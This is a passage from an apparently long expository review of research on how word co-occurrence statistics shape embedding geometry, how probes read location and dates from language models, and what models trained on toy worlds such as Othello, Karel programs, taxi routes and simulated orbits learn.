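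The obvious explanation for the circle is that writers often mention neighbouring months together. The same study tested this by removing the information about how often any two months co-occur. The paper describes this as removing every sentence that contains two months, but the experiment actually set each entry for a pair of months in the table of counts to the value expected by chance. This is a slightly weaker intervention, since a sentence such as "The ski season runs from December to March" still contributes its counts of *ski* with each month.

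The months still formed a circle in the right order. With vectors of 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the dot products between months were even close to the original entries that the researchers had removed.

Their explanation is that the time of year is a latent variable affecting many words. *Ski* occurs more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. Suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is:

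P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

K depends only on the interval between the two words' peak times. The symmetry therefore follows from how the season affects every seasonal word, and no longer has to be an assumption about months.

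The four seasons can show how other words make up for missing entries. We can add ten words with the same seasonal pattern for each season, such as *snow* and *ski* for winter, and set all the entries among the four season names to zero. The two strongest eigenvectors of the new 44-word matrix again put *winter*, *spring*, *summer* and *autumn* on a circle, with a radius of 0.82 compared with 0.89 before. These eigenvectors still separate *winter* from *summer* because *winter* co-occurs with *snow* and *summer* with *beach*.

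Compression is essential here because keeping every eigenvector of the 44-word matrix, including those with negative eigenvalues, reproduces the matrix exactly, zeros included. Keeping only the strongest eigenvectors discards the zeros, because they don't fit the rest of the matrix. These missing entries matter less when there are more seasonal words.

Karkada and colleagues checked this by factorising a small table for the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the entries for pairs of months, and the months came out in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, the months had no clear order. This is good evidence for the latent-variable explanation, because the other words help to order the months only if the season affects them too.

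### Chords, stars and family trees

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. A symmetry is a rearrangement that leaves the matrix unchanged, such as moving every month along by one place. Such rearrangements form a group, meaning that they can be combined and undone. For any finite group, and for rotations of a sphere, the paper derives the coordinates that the word vectors must have if the statistics have that symmetry. In the special case of cycles like the year, these coordinates are waves around a circle.

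One test used the 24 major and minor three-note chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a chord moves every note by the same interval, and inverting it turns major into minor and minor into major. A matrix unchanged by these operations accounts for 82% of the variation in the real co-occurrence matrix. Given this symmetry, the theory predicts that the major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. The strongest pair of coordinates arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and the predicted directions match the real ones with an average cosine of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

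Earlier researchers had found that large language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues also looked for this sphere in word vectors from four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens. The match was rough, with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. Some match was expected, because they had chosen these four from 24 astronomy books in which they compared co-occurrence with closeness in the sky, and in these four the two were related. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times larger showed almost no relation between them. The kind of text can therefore matter much more than the amount, as it did for self-containedness.

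The paper acknowledges that many families of words won't have such a symmetry. Nava and Wyart (2026) develop a related theory for categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into a tree of kinds, co-occur more often. They prove for an idealised tree that the strongest patterns separate broad branches and weaker ones separate finer branches. In their example, one direction divides plants from animals, and later ones divide birds from fish and flowers from trees. Word vectors and Gemma 2B matched the predictions much better than chance across many such trees, though the researchers selected regular trees and excluded ambiguous words.

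### A shape without labels

Pair counts can therefore carry the shape of a hidden variable, whether it is a cycle, a line, a map or a tree. Mathematically, compressed vectors can recover that shape only if the variable affects co-occurrence in a regular way and strongly enough to stand out from other influences on the text. It also helps if the variable affects many words. The vectors may not capture a property that matters greatly to people but has little effect on word use.

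This is very clear confirmation of the weak reading of the distributional hypothesis. The seasons influence what people write, so someone with only the co-occurrence counts can recover a cycle. The recovered structure reflects how writers discuss time, which is why the wars bend the line of historical years.

The shape doesn't determine what the words refer to. In the four-season matrix, we can exchange *spring* and *autumn* without changing a single entry, so the matrix can't determine which direction the year runs. Seasonal words such as *harvest* distinguish the two in real text, but then we need to know what *harvest* refers to, as in the permutation argument. Bach's chords also have a precise geometry, even though a chord doesn't refer to anything in the way that *January* refers to a month.

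A model that arranges hues in a colour wheel after training only on text is not grounded in the usual sense, though Karkada and colleagues suggest it has developed "a form of perceptual grounding". Søgaard's radio could match its colour words to colours only because it also had a camera.

### Opposites, word order and negation

Pair counts are much less reliable for opposites, because *hot* and *cold*, like *good* and *bad*, occur with many of the same words. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) assumes that each text mixes several topics, each with its own word frequencies, and proves that two words get identical vectors if one is, say, twice as common as the other in every topic. This is reasonable for *sofa* and *couch*, but *hot* and *cold* would also get identical vectors if the ratio of their frequencies were the same in cookery, weather and plumbing.

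The attribute model leads to the same conclusion. *Hot* and *cold* share almost every attribute, since both are adjectives that describe temperature. They differ on one, and the distance between their vectors depends on how strongly that attribute affects the surrounding words. In the *king* and *queen* example, changing royalty moves a word by 2.1 and changing gender moves it by only 0.9, because gender has a weaker effect on co-occurrence. An attribute can reverse the truth of a sentence but barely affect which words appear nearby.

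Some opposites, such as winter and summer, are on opposite sides of the circle because they appear near different words. But the distance between two vectors reflects how much the words' contexts differ, so it can't by itself separate synonyms from opposites that people use in the same contexts.

Word order is lost even earlier, during counting. The tables in the studies of months combine counts of left and right neighbours, so they don't show whether writers usually put January before or after February. Researchers can recover some information about order by counting each side separately, much as Harris's definition of an environment includes position. Those counts would still describe only two words at a time.

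Negation needs at least three. Consider a tiny corpus in which these four sentences are equally common:

- It was hot, so she wore sandals.
- It was not hot, so she wore boots.
- It was cold, so she wore boots.
- It was not cold, so she wore sandals.

*Hot* and *cold* each occur once with *sandals* and once with *boots*. *Not* also occurs once with each of these words. *Hot* and *cold* therefore have identical pair counts and identical vectors. Yet anyone who reads the start of a sentence can predict the footwear with certainty. The footwear depends on the combination of words, just as the third bit depends on the combination of the two random bits in the experiment by Shai and colleagues.

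Real writers use *hot* without *not* far more often than with it, so *hot* would probably occur more with *sandals* and *cold* more with *boots*. This would separate the two words' vectors, but it wouldn't show what *not* does. Adding the vectors for the words in "not hot" would still give a result close to *hot*, because *not* occurs with almost every word and has no strong associations. To learn that "not hot" goes with *boots*, a system has to use the probabilities of whole sequences.

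## Reading places, dates and feelings out of word vectors and language models

The geometry of months and American states suggests that co-occurrence counts contain facts about the world as well as relations among words. Researchers usually look for such facts with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property such as latitude from word vectors or a language model's internal numbers. Successful probes are among the best-known evidence that language models have learned a model of the world, but this evidence is harder to interpret because probes also succeed on static word embeddings.

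### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher runs thousands of place names through a language model and records the d numbers in one layer at the end of each name. A linear probe predicts latitude as a weighted sum of these numbers:

predicted latitude = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Training chooses the weights that minimise:

Σ (true latitude − predicted latitude)² + λ Σ wᵢ²

The first sum runs over the places in the training set. The second, called a ridge penalty, discourages large weights. It matters because d may be 4,096 or more, which is enough weights to memorise a lot. The researcher then tests the probe on places that were not in the training set. The usual score is:

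R² = 1 − Σ (true − predicted)² / Σ (true − mean)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R². If three people died in 1500, 1600 and 1700, and the probe predicts 1550, 1600 and 1650, R² is 1 − 5,000/20,000, or 0.75. If they had died in 1000, 1500 and 2000 and the errors were the same size, R² would be 0.99. A high R² can therefore result from accurate predictions or from widely spread true values.

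Testing a probe on new places shows that it hasn't merely memorised names, but doesn't show what it has learned instead. For example, a probe trained on Lyon and Marseille could place Toulouse fairly well just from signs that Toulouse is French.

### From newspapers to Llama-2

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped 50 large American cities without giving the program any coordinates. They applied latent semantic analysis to samples from three newspapers to measure the similarity of each pair of cities, then arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together. One axis correlated with longitude and the other with latitude. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.32 for the *Wall Street Journal* and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the other two newspapers. When 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a blank sheet, their average positions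 were much more strongly correlated with the true ones, at 0.81 and 0.83.

Counting how often the city names occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. In a controlled experiment, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that standard distributional models needed direct co-occurrence to rebuild a map, but a model based on stored instances did not depend on how often the names co-occurred. The months, however, still formed a circle without counts of how often they occurred together.

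Other properties need a different method. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are, and a single distance between their vectors can't represent both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, therefore measured each word's position along a line between opposites:

size of *horse* = **horse** · (**large** − **small**)

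They averaged over several pairs of opposites and tested 52 combinations, such as animals by danger or cities by cost. They compared the results for each with ratings from 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47, and the correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender and −0.15 for cities by cost. When they used only one end of each line, the median fell to 0.06. Opposites often have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share and leaves the direction in which they differ.

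Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes on a much larger scale. For the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. It was 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died. Nonlinear probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn representations that reflect the real world, rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

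Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could produce a map even if the model represented only which country a place is in. If the model has a separate internal feature for each country, the probe can give the feature for France a weight equal to France's latitude, so the map comes from the probe's training data. To test for this, they left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, where chance is 0.5. The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not at the right coordinates. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents position.

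### The same probes on static vectors

A commenter on jacob_drori's blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024) suspected that very simple models would give a similar result, because the names of nearby places are associated in text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this idea on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He kept their training and test split and their type of probe, but replaced the language model's internal numbers with static word embeddings. He represented a name by the average of its words' vectors, so the vector for *Caspian Sea* is usually halfway between those for *caspian* and *sea*.

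With three published sets of embeddings, R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Individual words give some idea of where this information comes from. British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising* have vectors closer to those of eastern places, while *ucla* and *purdue* are closer to western ones.

The Llama-2 models score much higher, but part of the gap comes from ambiguous names. An average of word vectors can't distinguish John Adams the president from John Adams the composer. Barenholtz therefore also tested fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which a program had learned from the words around links to each article and from the articles it was linked with. These are the results for test items that have an article vector:

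| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
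| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on R² for places, but their typical error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower a model's score even when most of its predictions are better. The comparison also favours the article vectors because each one is already matched to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to identify it from the name. Even so, the comparison shows that fixed associations can support most of a probe's success once the name is no longer ambiguous.

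### Country and century

The language models' remaining advantage is mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of a country's places for each of them would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and knowing only a person's century would give 1.00, to two decimal places, for year of death. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, neither the word vectors nor the language models exceeded 0.12. A country's places share a language, a currency and institutions, so better word associations could account for much of the advantage.

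But these figures probably understate how much local geography Llama-2 contains. Training a probe on the whole world reduces its error most by getting countries right, even if it loses detail within them. When Barenholtz removed the part of the model's internal numbers that a country label could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlation for latitude rose from 0.35 to 0.55. He did not retest Gurnee and Tegmark's separate set of American places, for which a probe on the same model had an R² of 0.80. Knowing the country can't explain that result, although knowing the state might explain much of it.

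When Barenholtz trained the probes without one continent and tested them on it, every probe did worse than guessing the mean, with R² between −0.94 and −0.03. When he left out a block of years instead, R² ranged from −0.27 for the article vectors to 0.19 for Llama-2. The continent test is severe because a probe trained without the Americas has almost no examples of far-western longitudes. Even Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees in that case. Some of the failure may therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

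*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with a method that needs no trained probe. The method uses commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector, and defines a time axis as the difference between the vectors of a few late texts and a few early ones. On the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the axis from one model ordered about 90% of pairs of speeches correctly. On daily news from 2020 to 2025, the method ordered dates well between the examples that defined the axis, but not outside them.

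Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects how the content of the news changed over a particular period rather than an abstract dimension of time. Changes in topic, jargon and grammar could all contribute. In preliminary tests, the signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names, as one would expect if many other words also carry it. Their world map had a similar weakness. It put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because the statue has many replicas, or because *statue* and *liberty* are common words.

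### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same comparison to claims about feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in the internal numbers of 25 language models that separates sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", from control sentences. The measure is the chance that a random pain sentence ranks above a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on new sentences, and averaged static vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88. Keyword counts reached at most 0.73. But the static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences only weakly, with scores of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 language models separated the two.

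A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used stories in which a character feels an emotion that the story never names. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used a similar set covering twelve emotions. Averaged word vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story that leaves out the word *grief* still has funerals, tears or an empty chair in it, and the vectors for these words are close to the one for *grief*.

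### A rough map in the word counts

These comparisons weaken the argument that successful probes show a language model has a model of the world. A probe can find coordinates in vectors that contain only fixed word associations, so finding them in a language model doesn't show that the model has anything more. Probes make smaller errors on language models than on word vectors, which could be due to richer associations or a different kind of representation. Barenholtz's experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, and he doesn't conclude that language models lack a model of the world.

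But the same results strengthen the case that co-occurrence statistics, even in the narrow sense, carry information about the world. Averaged word vectors account for about half the variation in where places are and when people died. The article vectors account for about four-fifths, though they also draw on Wikipedia's links. Karkada and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect this, since location and date affect which words writers use. Gurnee and Tegmark draw too sharp a contrast between superficial statistics and representations of the real world, because the statistics themselves contain rough information about locations and dates.

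The map still doesn't determine what the names refer to. To train a probe, a researcher supplies real latitudes already matched with place names. Louwerse and Zwaan used no such labels, and they note that their method can't distinguish a correct map from one with north and south reversed.

### Whether a model uses the information

A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the model's internal numbers and check whether the output changes, as Balcells and colleagues did with belief states.

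Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with text saying that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade for all three works they tested. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) used a probe to edit the location of cities inside GPT-Neo, a small language model, and then asked the model for each city's country. Moving the locations towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it almost to zero.

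That collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large enough change in almost any direction might damage the model. A more specific test moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, though not by enough to change the answer. However, the scores came from a separate classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions.

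As a safeguard, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each change with random changes of the same size. Random directions may not be a strict enough control, though. In an experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a direction meant for a different task had a larger effect (0.67) than a direction of the same size meant for the task itself (0.54).

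Another approach is to copy a model's internal numbers from one prompt to another, so that the inserted numbers are ones the model itself produced. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 2 2B on sentences that place a British town "near the city of" somewhere. They then inserted some of the resulting numbers while the model processed sentences that place the town farther away, for example two hundred miles. In their preliminary results, the model's predictions moved towards those for *near*, and the effect was generally stronger for longer distances.

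A representation may also be useful to a model for some purposes and not others. In an experiment reported in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers changed the decoded position of an object and then asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the new position in all 100 cases for *above*, *below* and *left*, but in only 5 of 100 for *behind*.

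Even a clean causal result wouldn't show that a model has a map. A model that used only the association between Toulouse and France could still predict that shops in Toulouse take euros, and changing that association would change its answer. Barenholtz suggests testing places that aren't where their names imply. For example, a prompt might describe an invented town called New Marseille on the north coast of Norway and ask about its winters. Such tests are easier to interpret in models trained on board games, where researchers know the position of every piece and can check whether editing it changes the model's next move.

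## Experiments with models trained on small, fully known worlds

A short list of rules determines which sequences are possible in a board game or a toy programming language. Researchers can generate millions of sequences from these rules, train a model only on them, and work out the true state of the game or program after every token. They can then compare the model's internal numbers with that state, change the numbers, and check whether the predictions change as the rules require. By contrast, nobody knows exactly what process produced the training text of a commercial language model, because that process includes millions of writers and everything they were writing about.

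These studies often test whether a model has a "world model". A common working definition, given in *MetaOthello* (2026), is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. A model could have such a representation without using it.

### An Othello board that the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

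Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no information about the grid or the colours of the discs. The trained model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it wasn't recalling whole games, they trained another copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

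A probe with a hidden layer used the model's activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20% even on the trained model.

To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They chose a position and one disc to flip.
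2. They adjusted the model's internal numbers in small steps until the probe reported the new colour.
3. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information about earlier moves.
4. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed.

The edit reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data could have reached them.

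Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had failed. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. Let s be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then:

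colour = s × t

A disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is the product of two values, s and t. The value s is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is the colour of the player about to move. A linear probe can read s, but no weighted sum of s and t equals their product. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour, it was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 75.0% for colours. They could then flip a disc by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's internal numbers, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

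The model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. By then few squares are empty, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may partly rely on a simpler rule. But editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both methods.

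### What a program is doing halfway through

Karel is a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used five of its commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. They trained a transformer on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program in the training text came after five starting grids and the grids it produced from them, but the text never included the grids in between.

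The trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given new pairs of grids. Only about 10% of its programs were correct halfway through training, and only about 25% were correct three-quarters of the way through.

Jin and Rinard then used probes to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle, after each command the model wrote. Success was hard to interpret, because the model might only be storing a list of commands, which the probe had learned to carry out. So they trained new probes on the same internal numbers but changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they gave every command a different meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. If the model stored only a list of commands, the probes should learn the new meanings about as well as the real ones.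 The scores below combine accuracy on the three properties:

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Every meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 2-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes always scored higher on the real meanings, which supports the conclusion that the model represents what the program is doing. But much of each score could come from computation in the probe rather than the model, especially for the more powerful probes.

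The control may also overstate how much of the result is due to the model. When every command's meaning changes, the marker commands become turns, which makes the robot's path harder to follow. The prompt also shows where the robot ends up under the real meanings, which helps a probe for those meanings but not one for the altered meanings. The swapped version avoids only the first problem, and in that version the probe for the real meanings does better by only 1.7 to 5.9 points.

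These examples of what programs do resemble the programmers' tests that Julian Michael discussed. The experiment shows that a model can learn something about steps the text leaves out when the text includes the results, but most code comes with far fewer examples.

### Symbols that fit in the same places

Logical words can be harder to learn than the rules of a game, because they are grammatically interchangeable. In a formal language, any formula with AND is still well formed if OR replaces it. A corpus of random formulas would therefore have the same statistics for both symbols, and no learner could tell which was which. The statistics differ only if writers choose what to say according to what is true. For example, a truthful writer can write "NOT p" after "p OR q" but not after "p AND q".

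*AND does not mean OR* (Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick, 2021) used formal languages to test whether models learn the difference between AND and OR from form alone. None of the training corpora produced a model that clearly separated the two. This result is compatible with the theorem that an ideal model's probabilities reveal entailment, since a real model may fail to extract information that is in the text.

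Expressions whose values change with context cause further difficulty. In their 2022 study of artificial logics, Wu and colleagues also examined how English sentences about beliefs depend on context. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" name the same man, so swapping the names can't change whether "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" is true, but it can change whether "Ann believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" is true, because Ann may not know that both names refer to him. The language models they tested represented this effect of context poorly.

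Models can still learn patterns that simple co-occurrence counts miss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, made up a language with two patterns, BAA and ABA. Sequences containing BAA also contained a token of type M and never one of type N, while sequences containing ABA contained a token of type N and never one of type M. Other sequences had neither pattern but contained M, N or both, which made M and N statistically independent of each other. Both patterns contain two As and one B, so M and N co-occur equally often with A tokens and equally often with B tokens. Models trained to fill in masked tokens nevertheless learned to separate M from N. In a control language where M and N both appeared with ABA, a model failed to separate them even after 15 times as much training.

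This doesn't quite show that the models went beyond pairs of tokens. M sometimes comes immediately before B, but N never can, because the B in ABA always has an A on each side. Counts of ordered pairs would therefore separate M from N, and the control language removes that clue too. A completion test is better evidence. When the models were given "blank, B, A, blank" with an M elsewhere in the sequence, they put nearly all the probability for the last blank on A tokens. With an N, they did the same for the first blank. The right answer depends on the combination of tokens, which is hard to work out from pairs.

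### Synonyms that share contexts, and synonyms that don't

Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, compared a training corpus in which the distributional hypothesis held with one in which it did not. Their artificial language had pairs of synonyms, such as a₁ and b₁, and two sources of sentences that combined meanings differently. In the first corpus, both sources used the two words of each pair at random, so synonyms had the same contexts. In the second, one source used only the a-words and the other only the b-words, so synonyms had different contexts.

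Both models were then trained to recognise certain sequences of meanings. The model whose synonyms shared contexts needed fewer examples. After learning the task with a-words, it could also do it with their synonyms, the b-words, though further training on a-words eroded this ability. The other model couldn't transfer to b-words at all. This is direct evidence that similar distributions can help a model treat synonyms alike.

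But when the words stayed the same and the test sentences came from the other source, the two models did about equally well, and both beat a model with no initial training. Shared contexts therefore couldn't explain the benefit of initial training. In tests of BERT, a model trained on real text, on sentiment and inference tasks, the words it treated as synonyms after training on a task also didn't depend on what it had learned about them beforehand.

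These results limit how much the distributional hypothesis can explain why training on text helps. The benefit could still come from text statistics, because the version of the hypothesis tested covers only synonyms, and a corpus contains many other regularities.

### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves can be weak evidence that a model represents the state of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

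"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests continuations longer than a single step. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection and its destination is the same, the same directions should be possible after both. Causal states are a similar idea, but they are defined by how probable each continuation is, not just whether it is possible.

They applied the test to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, whose map had 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. To test the models further, the researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one:

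| Training routes | Number of routes | Current intersection found by probe | Same-place test (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time. But the first two almost always failed after detours, even though a probe could usually read the taxi's location from their internal numbers. The model trained with traffic was much larger than the first and had over ten times as many training routes, yet it did no better. This suggests that the variety of the routes matters more than their number.

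This may be partly because the models were trained to predict shortest routes. A turn that takes the taxi away from its destination never appears in a shortest route, so a perfect predictor would give it a probability of zero whether or not there was a street there. Training therefore put little pressure on the models to learn those streets.

Random walks were more likely to teach a model the whole map, but the model trained on them still failed the same-place test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from that model's routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others. The test is strict, though, because a model fails on a pair of routes if even one of 30 continuations sampled after one route includes a turn that the model gives less than 1% probability after the other. A model can fail the test and still handle detours well.

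Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between two of Li and colleagues' Othello models. They tested whether each model treated different openings that led to the same board as equivalent. The model trained on random games scored 0.98, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game model still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship model completed only 5%. Champions avoid most legal moves, so their games leave out much of the evidence about the rules. But the championship model was also trained on only about 112,000 games, so the comparison doesn't show whether the variety or the amount of data caused the difference.

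### Orbits without the law of gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is:

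F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. The formulas for five samples of solar systems were all different, and none was correct. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same method found the right law when the predictions came from a model that had the true masses and positions.

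The force test may require information that the orbits don't contain. The force on a planet depends on its mass, m₂, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Even a perfect predictor of orbits might therefore be unable to infer m₂. This can't explain why distance is missing from the formula, but it means that failure to recover the whole law is not clear evidence of a failure to learn from the orbits.

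*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together. After training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too low for computing distances accurately. Liu and colleagues instead gave a model the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to correct its own errors.

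What their model learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998, but forces with only about 0.9. With two positions, it recovered forces with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. Over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³

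Positions are measured from the sun. The first two terms give the planet's next position if it moved in a straight line, and the last term accounts for the pull of gravity. A model given a long history of positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse predicted long paths more accurately because using many observations reduces the effect of noise.

Liu and colleagues' solar systems were simpler than the original ones, since every sun had the same mass and the planets' masses played no role. Even so, the result shows that lower prediction error doesn't necessarily lead to the description that a scientist would regard as more fundamental. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are both true descriptions of an orbit, but the model that came closer to Newton's made worse predictions.

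### How words become linked to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a link between a word and its surroundings forms during training. They used transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had one token in the notes and an unrelated token in speech, so a model could learn that the two tokens for *book* go together only from how people used them.

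The researchers compared how well a model predicted the spoken word *book* after a note that mentioned a book and after the same note with *toy* instead. The matching note helped transformers more as training went on. Early in training, it helped most for words whose spoken and note tokens often appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. Later, this correlation weakened while the benefit continued to grow. LSTMs, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, hardly benefited from the notes.

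In the transformers, certain components in the middle layers copied information from the note to the point where the model predicted the word. Turning these components off raised the average loss from 4.77 to 5.62, while turning off the same number of randomly chosen components left it at 4.76. The pattern was similar when photographs replaced the notes.

Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the later gains. That is reasonable for co-occurrence in the narrow sense, but the model may still have learned the links from richer statistics of the same sequences. A simpler explanation for the weaker correlation may be that common words reach their maximum benefit early and rarer words catch up, which would make the benefit depend less on frequency even if co-occurrence taught the model every link.

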